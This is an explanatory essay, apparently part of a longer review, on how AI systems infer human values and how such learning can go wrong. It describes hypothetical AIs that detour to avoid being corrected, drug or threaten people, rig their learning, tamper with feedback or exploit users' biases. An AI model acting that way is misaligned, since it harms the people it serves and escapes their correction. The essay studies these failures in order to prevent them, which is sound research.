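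*Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) describes a landlord who pays a tenant's heating bill and offers the tenant money to change the thermostat setting. The smallest payment that would persuade the tenant is at most any offer they accept and more than any offer they refuse. But each refusal leaves the landlord with a high heating bill, so the landlord has to weigh the cost of a more exact measurement against what it would save. The paper also suggests using incentives for people who are unaware of their own preferences or in denial about them, such as preferences about healthy food or exercise. These people can accept or refuse an offer even though they may be unable to say what they want.

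The person doesn't always have to know their own rewards at the start. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) consider someone who is still learning what each action is worth to them and so makes mistakes. Their estimator uses only the incentives on offer and the person's choices, and they prove that its estimates become accurate as data accumulates. The proof requires a limit on how often the person chooses something other than their best option.

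Later work on environment design selects informative situations without offering the person anything. After each demonstration in a maze, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues works out which reward functions are still plausible. For each maze it could use next, it finds the best plan it could make from this information, then picks the maze where that plan is expected to fall furthest short of what someone who knew the true rewards could achieve. In their example, three mazes were enough to locate all the goals and most of the lava squares the person was avoiding. The method assumes a noisily rational person, so one wrong turn doesn't rule out the true reward function.

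### What the measurement requires

The AI has to know what its offers are worth to the person. If they are worth half what the AI thinks, the person in the concert example will stay only if the AI offers what it believes is 0.74 per evening, and the AI will estimate the value of a concert as −0.74 instead of −0.37. This mistake is fairly harmless if the AI measures everything with the same kind of offer, because every value doubles and their order stays the same. It causes problems if the AI compares the result with another person's values, or if the worth of the offer changes from one use to the next, as with chocolate, where the tenth piece is usually worth less than the first.

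The offer also has to add to the person's intrinsic reward without altering it. If being paid to attend concerts made someone enjoy them less, the AI would measure the value of a paid concert rather than an unpaid one.

The AI also needs to know how much the person discounts future rewards, unless the offered reward is spread over the same period as the rewards being measured. In Theorem 1 the person receives the task reward at every step, so θ and R extend over the same period and discounting doesn't affect the choice. With a short-term reward, it does. In the earlier example, the person would have to attend a hundred daily concerts worth −0.1 each. If their discount factor is 0.9 per day, they will agree in exchange for a single reward worth about 0.9 today. An AI that thought their discount factor was 0.99 would conclude that each concert was worth only about −0.014. If the AI instead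 offered a reward at each concert, the person would require 0.1 per concert with either discount factor.

A person who looks ahead also considers future offers. Zhang and Parkes assume that the person responds to the current incentives without considering how their response will affect later ones, and Reddi and Brunskill make a similar assumption. Someone who realised that each refusal led to a better offer could refuse offers they would otherwise accept, and the AI would overestimate how large an offer they need.

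### Finding a price and paying for an answer

In Armstrong's example, the AI makes a single offer of a short-term reward for a "yes" to the reward function r. If it varied the size of the reward, it could find the point at which the answer changes, which would be much harder to misread than the answer to a single offer.

As before, b is the value of the payment for "yes", and wL is the later loss as the person weighs it. A negative b means the AI pays for "no". A perfectly rational person says "yes" to a false r only when b is greater than wL. If r is true, they say "yes" unless the AI pays them more than wL to say "no". The price of a "yes" is therefore wL if r is false and −wL if r is true. As long as w and L are both above zero, the AI can tell whether r is true just from whether the price is positive or negative, without knowing w or L.

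In the earlier example, where L is 10, a dose worth 1 misled the AI because it assumed that w was 1 when w was really 0.05. If it had tried smaller doses, it would have found that the price was 0.5. It could then have concluded that r is false, because the price is positive, and that its assumption about w was wrong, because it expected a price of 10. If the person is noisily rational, the price is the dose at which both answers are equally likely. With β at 1 and no dose, this person would say "yes" about 38% of the time if r were false and 62% of the time if it were true, so the AI would need to ask repeatedly to tell which is the case.

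Offering the dose worth 20 would again teach the AI almost nothing. The halving search works because the person might accept or refuse each offer, and the AI can't decide in advance which it will be.

The method still depends on θ staying the same when the offer changes. If the AI considered compound reward functions that depend on the offer, it could conclude that the person dislikes concerts when the payment is 0.25 and loves them when it is 0.5. The AI would then be measuring a different value with every new offer. It can exclude such functions and still account for ordinary conditional preferences. For example, it can treat having a bicycle and not having one as different situations and measure the value of a pump in each. But some sensible preferences depend on the price. The shopper who bought mostly chocolate when chocolate was expensive and mostly tea when tea was expensive may have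 been buying presents and wanted them to look generous.

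## The argument that a sound learner cannot steer itself by its own offers

When the AI searched for the value of a concert, it chose each offer but could not choose the person's response. Paul Christiano made this point more generally in the comments on Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. If a person's values exist before the AI acts, and the AI's observations depend on those values, nothing the AI does can change the conclusion it expects to reach.

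### Why the expected conclusion stays the same

Let R be a possible reward function, a an action by the AI, such as offering chocolate for a "yes", and o what the AI then observes. The AI starts with a probability P(R) and ends with P(R | o, a), the probability of R given the offer and the reply. Before it hears the reply, it can average the probabilities it might end up with, weighting each by how likely that reply is:

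Σₒ P(o | a) × P(R | o, a) = Σₒ P(R, o | a) = P(R | a)

P(R | a) = P(R)

The first line is true of any consistent set of probabilities. The second line is the assumption that the AI's action does not affect what the person values. Together they imply that the average equals the starting probability, whichever action the AI takes. This result is called conservation of expected evidence, and Christiano calls a learning process unbiased if it has this property for every sequence of actions.

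If the paid question involves a dose worth 1, a stake of 10 and a person who gives later losses a weight of 0.05, an AI that knows all this and initially assigns r a probability of 1% gets a "yes" about 62% of the time, which raises the probability to about 1.3%. It gets a "no" about 38% of the time, which lowers the probability to about 0.5%. The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is 1%. A different dose changes how often the AI gets each answer and how far each answer moves the probability, but the weighted average remains 1%.

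Armstrong argued that an AI with several models of human error would steer its choice among them. The same two lines apply if R stands for a pair of a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. If both exist before the AI acts, the AI can't expect its own actions to move it towards a convenient pair.

### Robots that avoid or force an answer

Some simple learners do not have this property. Christiano referred Armstrong to one of Christiano's earlier posts on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, which describes a robot delivering a parcel. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the parcel at home and 40% to the office, and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. It acts on whichever reward function best explains what it has seen so far, currently "home". On its way it could pass the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user might correct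 it.

Under the reward function "home", avoiding the user is worth 1, because the parcel will certainly go home. Meeting the user is worth only 0.6, because the robot has a 40% chance of changing its plan. The robot will therefore make a detour to avoid being told what the user wants.

The post on Arbital gives two remedies. The robot could learn what people want it to do as well as which outcomes they want, since most users would say it shouldn't avoid them. Or it could treat the user's wish as a fixed fact and judge each plan by what it will believe about that fact after all its observations, including future ones. Avoiding the user is then worth 0.6, because the robot would have to guess, and meeting the user is worth 1.

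Armstrong replied that the second remedy depends on what defines the wish. In his delivery example, described earlier, the wish is whatever the user says when the robot asks. Suppose a delivery to the office is worth 0.9 instead of 1 because the trip takes extra energy. Asking neutrally is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.96. Forcing the user to say "home" is worth 1, so the robot forces them.

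In this version, the robot's action determines the wish, so the second line of the derivation is false. Christiano thought this was a strange way to set up the problem, and that it was much more natural to treat the user's words as a result of preferences they already have. Under that approach, the robot learns nothing from a forced "home". Delivering the parcel home afterwards is worth only 0.6, so the robot does better to ask neutrally. Armstrong answered that most proposals for learning values don't meet Christiano's condition, and that he had not seen "a decent Bayesian approach" to the problem.

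### Predicting with one model and interpreting with another

Christiano thought his argument also covered an AI with a bad model of people. Suppose an AI believes that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does, and it could easily make someone say this. The AI has no reason to believe the statement if it knows that its action would cause it, and no reason to take the action if it doesn't know this. Christiano wrote that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that would do what Armstrong feared.

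An AI can still misread a person through the paid question without trying to, because conservation of expected evidence holds for the answers the AI expects, which may differ from the answers it gets. An AI that wrongly assumes the person gives later losses their full weight expects to hear "yes" to r only about 1% of the time, so it has no reason to ask in the hope of being convinced. But if r is false and the person's actual weight is 0.05, they say "yes" 62% of the time, and each "yes" makes the AI about 99% sure of r. Over many such people, the AI's average confidence in r would be about 61%.

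Taylor made the same point with a heroin example. The AI starts with a 40% probability that the person likes heroin. A dose is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they dislike it. The AI assumes that the person will report their taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not it has drugged them. Giving them heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5, or −1, and the AI expects to learn just as much by asking without drugging them, so it does not give them heroin. It also predicts, wrongly, that a drugged person would probably say they disliked it.

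Taylor thought the AI would need two models that contradict each other to behave as Armstrong described. To score an action, the AI would use one model, which she called P, to predict the person's response, and the other, Q, to infer what reward function that response implies.

With her numbers, suppose P correctly predicts that anyone the AI drugs will say they like heroin, while under Q that statement is still 80% reliable. The reply raises the probability that the person likes heroin from 40% to about 73%. The AI can predict this reply with certainty, so it scores the drug at 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, and gives it to them. The first line of the derivation fails here because the AI takes the probabilities of the replies from P and the conclusions from Q.

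Taylor objected that IRL and CIRL don't work this way, and that as far as she knew nobody had recommended it. Christiano added that if Q is a bad model, an AI that uses it will do badly anyway, and a second model won't help. A similar division does occur, though, in systems that learn from human feedback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes online reward modelling, in which a user keeps giving feedback while the system acts. A separate reward model converts the feedback into a reward function. The paper cites 2017 work by Christiano and others as a source of this approach. If the system can predict the feedback and the reward model treats it as accurate, the system may be able to get more reward by manipulating the user.

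### Armstrong's reply and the gunpoint case

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction. In his version, Q describes the person as always doing what is best by their own reward function, while P predicts that they will take more heroin if the AI drugs them and none if it doesn't. Both are correct if the person has a compound reward function, and they seem to conflict only if the reward function is simple.

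Christiano claimed that influencing what people say is impossible for an AI that thinks they are perfectly reliable. Armstrong answered "Yes and no," and gave the example of a person who declares happiness at gunpoint. By the AI's own assumptions, it isn't influencing anyone. But it acts just as a manipulative AI would, because it has concluded that the person likes being threatened.

This is the case Christiano thought impossible, in which an AI foresees how its action will affect what the person says and still believes them. The AI regards the threat as a condition under which the statement is true, rather than as a way to get a false statement.

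*Heroin model*, which Armstrong wrote after a conversation with Taylor, makes this precise, and both lines of the derivation hold in it. The AI is certain of the compound function before it acts, so forcing heroin on the person would not change its beliefs. Christiano's theorem is therefore correct, but the AI still forces the drug on the person because it believes they are better off with it. Taylor's other objection concerns the basis for that belief.

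### A constant added to one branch

In the comments on *Heroin model*, Taylor objected that the person never chooses whether the AI drugs them. The compound function has one branch for when the AI forces heroin on them and another for when it doesn't. Subtracting 1,000 from the first branch alone reverses the AI's decision without changing any of the person's choices. The table compares this with subtracting 1,000 everywhere.

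| Change to the compound function | Score for forcing | Score for not forcing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Forces heroin |
| 1,000 subtracted everywhere | −998 | −999 | Forces heroin |
| 1,000 subtracted only if the AI forces heroin | −998 | 1 | Leaves the person alone |

Adding the same constant to the reward function everywhere is harmless, since it changes neither the person's choices nor the AI's. In repeated IRL, the person's choices determine everything about the reward function except this constant, because the AI can set tasks in which the person moves from any situation to any other. In the heroin model, the person can't move between branches, so a different constant can be added to each branch without changing the person's choices.

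Another commenter on *Heroin model* described a drug whose only effect is to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. There is no reason to take it once, but anyone who has taken it has a strong reason to take more. Suppose withdrawal is worth −10 and everything else is worth 0. A person the AI has drugged will try very hard to get the next dose because it saves them from −10, but even a steady supply only returns them to 0. They are rational and their reward function is simple, yet an AI that took their eagerness as a measure of how well off they were would get the sign of the drug's effect wrong.

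Armstrong first responded that an AI should normalise reward functions, or put them on a common scale, before comparing them. He asked whether some procedure could do the same for the branches of a single compound function. Taylor replied that IRL doesn't need normalisation to deal with a constant added to a whole function, because the constant doesn't change its inferences. For branches, she thought the natural procedure was the one described earlier, which is to check whether the person tries to bring about the condition that separates them.

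This procedure works only if the person knows about the condition and can do something about it. Someone who doesn't know that the AI is considering drugging them will do nothing to prevent it. An AI that treated this inaction as indifference would have no reason to prefer either option, so any small advantage to itself could determine whether it drugged them.

They also disagreed about what to call the result. Taylor was willing to say that the AI manipulates the person into seeking rewards, but not that it makes their preferences easier to satisfy. Armstrong saw little difference. He wrote that if a single desire for heroin replaces someone's hard-to-satisfy preferences about art and meaning, that person's preferences do seem easier to satisfy.

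### Testing Taylor's prediction

Taylor predicted that the paid question would fail too, because r and r − 1000 are indistinguishable. Neither of them worked this out, so the analysis below uses the formulas given earlier. The result depends on whether the AI can foresee the person's answer.

Suppose first that it can't. The 1,000 then cancels out, because the formulas contain only the stake, a difference between two outcomes. If r gives the person 6 when the AI pursues the right goal and −4 when it pursues the wrong one, the stake is 10. Under r − 1000 the values are −994 and −1,004, and the stake is still 10. An AI that wrongly assumes the person gives later losses their full weight is just as misled as before.

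The speed-of-light example gives nearly the same result. If r is true, the person wants only that light should travel faster than 100 metres per second. It already does, so they lose nothing if the AI misunderstands them, and they say "yes" about 73% of the time just to get the dose. The AI assigns a probability of only 0.012% to a "yes" from anyone else, so a "yes" still raises its probability for r from 1% to about 98%.

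Suppose the AI can foresee that a person with a craving will say "yes" to anything. To keep its assumption that the person is rational and gives later losses their full weight, it adopts a compound reward function under which they value r₁ if it asks about r₁, and r₂ if it asks about r₂. It then asks whichever question leads to the higher score. If it could score 1 as measured by r₁ and 0.5 as measured by r₂, it asks about r₁. But the person doesn't choose which question the AI asks, so adding a different constant to the reward in each branch doesn't change their answers. If the AI subtracts 1,000 from r₁ in the branch where it asks about r₁, it asks about r₂ instead.

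Taylor's objection therefore undermines the AI's reason for preferring to hear one answer over another, but an AI with the wrong model of people can still believe the answer it gets.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Christiano's condition requires that the AI's average conclusion not depend on what the AI does, and that the conclusion be about something that exists beforehand. Armstrong noted in the 2016 discussion that the first requirement alone was not enough. He credited Taylor with the example of an AI that forces someone to answer a question at random. The AI can't predict the answer, so its expected conclusion doesn't change, but the answer has nothing to do with what the person wants.

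Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned this distinction into formal definitions. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the average conclusion depends on how the agent acts, and unriggable if it doesn't. It is uninfluenceable if its conclusions have the form

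P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where h is the history and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. In words, each possible environment determines how likely each reward function is, and the agent only has to find out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so becoming one is worth 10 by the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor is worth only 1 by the doctor reward function. The child uses the same rule in all the following cases, which differ only in what the child believes about the parents.

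If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they would name, the process is uninfluenceable, because both would give the same answer.

If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence the process, though. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker function, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor function. The environment is the same in both cases, so no fact about it can make both certainties correct.

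A learner can exploit an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward function rewards it if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it ends up rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

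A riggable process can even lead a learner to choose an action that is worse by every reward function. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because a banker can get 10 − 1 = 9 and a doctor only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process can.

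A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* found it odd that such an agent knows how its own action will change its conclusion. Armstrong agreed that this was a key part of the problem. If the AI can rig what a person says, their answer isn't a fact that the AI merely discovers. For example, a footnote in *Pitfalls* mentions an algorithm that is rewarded when a user enters the correct password, which gives it an incentive to tell them the password while nominally asking for it.

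The paper also proves a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected conclusions as some uninfluenceable one. In the example of the independent parents, the uninfluenceable process requires odd reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the true function is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. If they would disagree, it is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. Averaging the two cases in which the mother says "banker" gives the banker function, as it should. As with heroin, a learner can treat what looks like manipulation as the discovery of a fact if the reward functions are strange enough.

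### The gridworld results

Armstrong and colleagues built the child's problem as a small gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time, to see what learners do in practice. The money is one square north of the start, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker function gives 10 for collecting the money, the doctor function gives 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks neither parent keeps giving the two functions equal weight.

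The experiment compared an ordinary agent, which believes the first parent it asks, with a counterfactual agent. For the counterfactual agent, the correct reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. Both agents learned by trial and error, with a thousand runs for each setup. The "nominal" score is what the ordinary agent assigns to its own plan. The "actual" score is based on the mother's answer.

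| What the agent knows beforehand | Ordinary agent's plan | Nominal score | Actual score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
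| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to hear her say it before the banker function counts in full. The trip takes four extra turns, which reduces its reward by 0.4. In the second case, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with a reward of at most 1, so it avoids asking, as the delivery robot does. The banker function then keeps half its weight, and the agent values the money at 5, minus 0.1 for the turn.

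In the third case, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. When they agree, it scores 9.7 or 0.7, so it averages 2.45 over the four possibilities. The counterfactual agent walks further to reach the mother and averages 5.0.

The actual scores rest on the assumption that the mother is right. If the father were right, the ordinary agent would really earn its 5.2 in the third case, and the counterfactual agent would be obeying the wrong parent. The experiment therefore shows how badly a riggable learner can do by a standard that the researchers chose.

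### What the person would have said without the offer

The method behind the counterfactual agent can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change its goal. If the agent is told to maximise the function that the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the function that the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing about its goal from that message.

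When the AI offers a reward for an answer, this would make the person's reward function depend on what they would have said without the offer. The AI could give them heroin and hear "yes" to every r, but those answers would count only as evidence about what they would have said otherwise. It would also fix the heroin model, because the person avoids heroin when left alone, and that is the behaviour the AI would have to explain.

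The AI could still learn from offers. In Everitt and Hutter's version, the system uses everything it observes to estimate the feedback it would have received under some safe way of acting. Only that estimated feedback determines its reward function. An AI could use the concert offers to work out what the person would have said about concerts if it had made no offers. Everitt and Hutter argue that the system can take feedback from a safe way of acting at face value, so getting a reward function from it doesn't require a model of how people respond to manipulation.

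But someone has to choose the safe way of acting, and the choice affects the result. People may also lie out of politeness even when they are offered no reward. The method can also miss sensible conditional preferences, such as wanting a pump only if one has a bicycle. An AI that learned only from what the person would have wanted without its help would give them a bicycle but assign no value to the pump, unless the safe way of acting included asking what they would want if they had a bicycle.

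### How an uninfluenceable learner can still be wrong

The AI in *Heroin model* is uninfluenceable by the 2020 definition because it treats the person's reward function as an unchangeable fact. Everitt and Hutter also class CIRL as uninfluenceable. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong wrote that CIRL is free of bias "in principle, but not in practice".

In practice, people may not have settled all their values in advance. A commenter on the same post thought that someone's wish to be having a nice time probably exists before the AI acts, but that their preferences about the distant future probably don't exist in enough detail to guide it. Values may also change because of what the AI does, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from this possibility. In its framework, the system estimates a person's well-being from their behaviour, feedback and language, but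 the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their preferences may change, limit what the system is allowed to do. This is close to the remedy on Arbital in which the robot learns how people want it to behave.

Designers of an uninfluenceable learning process also lose some flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to get many things right in advance, including definitions of words such as "asking" and "parent". If the AI can offer a reward for an answer, they would also have to define what counts as an offer.

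The hardest part to get right is the rule that gives the probability of each answer for each reward function. Everitt and Hutter explain that the AI can't learn this rule from data within the model because it never observes the reward function itself, so the designers have to supply the rule. In one of their examples, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid and can get feedback from an expert or a fool. If the designers give both the same credibility, the agent may ask both and act on the average of their answers. It then ends up with the wrong reward function, even though it has no incentive to seek out the fool for a convenient reply.

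They suggest building the AI so that it doesn't resist people who want to correct this rule. That would help only if people noticed the mistake, and a confident AI may give them little sign of it. Christiano accepted in 2016 that specifying such a rule was very difficult, and said that objecting to this step would be a much more direct criticism of IRL than claiming that it manipulates people.

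## Whether behaviour can show that a person is rational

An AI misreads a "yes" given for a short-term reward when it is wrong about how the person chooses. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that an AI cannot learn how rational a person is from behaviour alone. In their setup, the AI already knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict what they would do in any situation and has nothing left to learn by watching. It still has to divide the policy into a reward function and a planner, neither of which it observes. Many pairs produce the same policy, just as many pairs of numbers have the same product.

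### Three explanations of one "yes"

The person who finds concerts boring says "yes" to get the chocolate. The sensible explanation is that they like chocolate, don't mind fibbing and gave little thought to the concerts that might follow. The table applies three other explanations from the paper to the same answer, each of which fits any behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | Why the person said "yes" | What an AI serving this function would do |
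|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever they would do in each situation, 0 for anything else | Saying "yes" was what they wanted | Let them carry on exactly as they are |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever they would do, 0 for anything else | Saying "yes" was the worst thing they could do | Stop them from doing whatever they are about to do |
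| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | They would have said it whatever they valued | Anything, since nothing matters to the person |

None of these explanations refers to chocolate or music, yet each predicts the person's reply to every question at every price, including the "no" they would give if there were no chocolate. New situations removed much of the uncertainty about a rational person's reward function, but they do not help distinguish between these explanations.

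The indifferent planner also gives a one-line proof that any reward function fits any behaviour. This planner ignores the reward function, so the AI can replace the zeros with anything, such as a wish about the speed of light. An AI that assumes nothing about planners can therefore settle on an arbitrary r without asking the person anything, whereas in Armstrong's argument the AI has to offer heroin for answering a question and assume that the person is rational.

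The shopper's two contradictory purchases don't prove irrationality either, because they fit a reward function that rewards the shopper for doing whatever they do. They don't fit any reward function that increases with the amount of each good.

The search for the value of a concert can rule out an anti-rational planner only if the AI assumes that the payments are good for the person. Under that assumption, an anti-rational person would become less willing to stay as the payment rose, but the person in the example became more willing. Without it, the same behaviour fits an anti-rational person who hates being paid just as well.

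### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the same data, a common rule is to prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. No pair that fits the policy can be much shorter, because a program could compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Each pair in the table needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, which might add 100 bits. A sensible pair also has to specify which of the person's acts are mistakes and how bad they are. If that adds 10,000 bits to the policy, and the AI halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, each pair in the table starts out 2^9,900 times as probable as the sensible one.

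These lengths are invented. The paper conjectures that the sensible pair is longer and gives supporting evidence, but doesn't prove it. In one experiment it cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that matches one person's judgement of what counts as a mistake therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

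Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. The sensible explanation of the rewarded "yes" is therefore about as simple as one in which the person hates chocolate, loves concerts and always chooses what is worst for them. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

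One reply is that people's mistakes may have a common cause. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and thought. Habits, for example, save people from planning when they are in a hurry. An AI that started from this assumption would prefer planners that save effort and would have no reason to consider one that always picks the worst option. It would also give more weight to a "yes" after long thought than to a quick one. Mindermann and Armstrong had already considered the idea extremely difficult to put into practice. The assumption also seems better suited to hasty answers than to craving, since someone who craves heroin may think for an hour about how to get it.

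The theorem also covers only behaviour, and there may be other evidence. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, judging from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means his hand is better. She calls either way, but an observer who could read her reasoning could tell which she wanted. To do this with a human brain, the observer would first have to know what each part of the calculation referred to.

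People routinely judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions they did not learn from observation. If an AI had the right normative assumptions, it could infer the rest from behaviour.

### Learning how people go wrong

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions an AI could manage with. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An AI that allows only for random errors can't infer that the student underestimated the work. An AI that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it attributes the late nights to a preference for immediate rewards, it may conclude that the student enjoys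 them. By that reasoning, deleting the draft would benefit the student, who could enjoy writing it again.

Their program represents the planner as a neural network and learns it from behaviour. It assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the person is close to rational or that the AI already knows what they are trying to achieve in some of the tasks. To use the near-rationality assumption, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a rational planner and then let it adjust to the behaviour.

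Twelve simulated people moved around small mazes with rewards in some squares. Some were rational and others were short-sighted, easily tempted or wrong about risks. Half of the twelve also made random errors. The table shows how much of the available reward an AI could collect for them using the reward function it had inferred. The last column shows how often the program predicted the next move in new mazes for the rational person who made no random errors.

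| What the program assumed | Average share of possible reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| It knows the person's rewards in some tasks | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| The person is close to rational | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Only that the person plans the same way in similar tasks | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Without a rational starting point, the program predicted people best but was almost useless at serving them. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem would lead one to expect this, since accurate predictions don't show that the AI has separated the planner from the reward function correctly. The share was 2.6% for each of the twelve simulated people, so the rewards the program inferred seem to have depended little on which person it was watching.

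The learned planners had a drawback, because a neural network only approximates planning. For an easily tempted person who made no random errors, an exact model of a rational planner earned 96.1% of the possible reward, while the network that started from near-rationality earned 87.5%. But for a person whose only fault was random error, the exact model earned 8.7% and the network 91.3%. All of these people were simulated, and the program learned from 8,000 demonstrations, far more than an AI could expect from one person answering questions.

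In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues keep the noisily rational model and estimate only its reliability parameter, β. They estimate β separately for each kind of feedback, since comparing two routes may be easier than demonstrating one. They tell participants which reward function to pursue and measure how often the participants make mistakes. This assumes that people can adopt an assigned goal and that they make mistakes about as often when pursuing their own goals.

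The AI can apply the same method when it offers a reward for answering "yes". In the earlier example, a person craving heroin values a dose at 1. Suppose the AI first offers them the dose for saying "yes" to claims it already knows to be true or false, half of each, with the same stake. The person says "yes" to about 82% of the true claims and 62% of the false ones. If the AI still thinks they give later losses their full weight, the β that best fits these answers is about 0.05. A "yes" to r then raises the probability of r from 1% to about 1.6%, close to the correct 1.3%. The AI still has the wrong explanation for the unreliable answers, but it now gives them little weight.

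The test has to take place while the person is craving the drug. If the AI tests them when they give later losses their full weight, it will estimate β at 1 and make the original mistake.

In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β helped with short-sighted people but not with optimists, who overestimate the chance of a good outcome. They also found that setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. When someone makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so an AI that assumes a high β, and so expects few mistakes, quickly rules out the true reward function. In a study with seven people, estimating β improved what the program learned from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the control was slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people already made almost optimally.

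Learning how people are irrational also makes them easier to exploit. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a system that recommends one video a day and gets a reward if the user watches to the end. When the system had information on both users' tastes and their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, they finished about 77% of the videos but ended each day about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. When the system simply chose the video they would most enjoy, they finished 46% and gained about 3 points a day. An AI with an estimate of how much craving has reduced someone's concern for later losses can give less weight to answers they give in exchange for a dose, but it can also use that estimate to work out how small a dose would get them to answer falsely.

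### How much error the inference can tolerate

A model of people will always be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake about the reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines this for an AI that sees the person's entire policy. If the AI assumes perfect rationality, any departure from that assumption can mislead it about the reward function. A model of noisy rationality tolerates more error. Even if the person's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula, the AI will correctly infer which behaviour is best for them, as long as they sometimes take every available action and are always most likely to take the best one.

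When the AI offers a person a dose for saying "yes", whether this condition holds depends on how much the dose is worth to them. Suppose r is false, so that "no" is the better answer, and the person's low concern for later losses is a mistake. If the dose is worth 0.3, they say "yes" about 45% of the time, so "no" is still more likely. If the dose is worth 1, they say "yes" 62% of the time, and an AI that assumes the best action is the most likely one will wrongly conclude that "yes" was better for them. "Yes" becomes the more likely answer once the dose is worth more than 0.5, the threshold for a false "yes" found earlier.

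The model also works with a wrong value of β. If the AI knows the whole policy, a wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward function by a constant, which leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. This doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues, whose program had only a few pieces of feedback and treated each one as stronger evidence than it was when β was too high.

An error about the discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that the AI must know the discount factor exactly to be sure of correctly inferring the best behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that any error in it, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at least 0.5 from the true one, on a scale where a reward function and its opposite are 1 apart. They had supposed in 2022 that a nearly correct value would give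 a nearly correct result.

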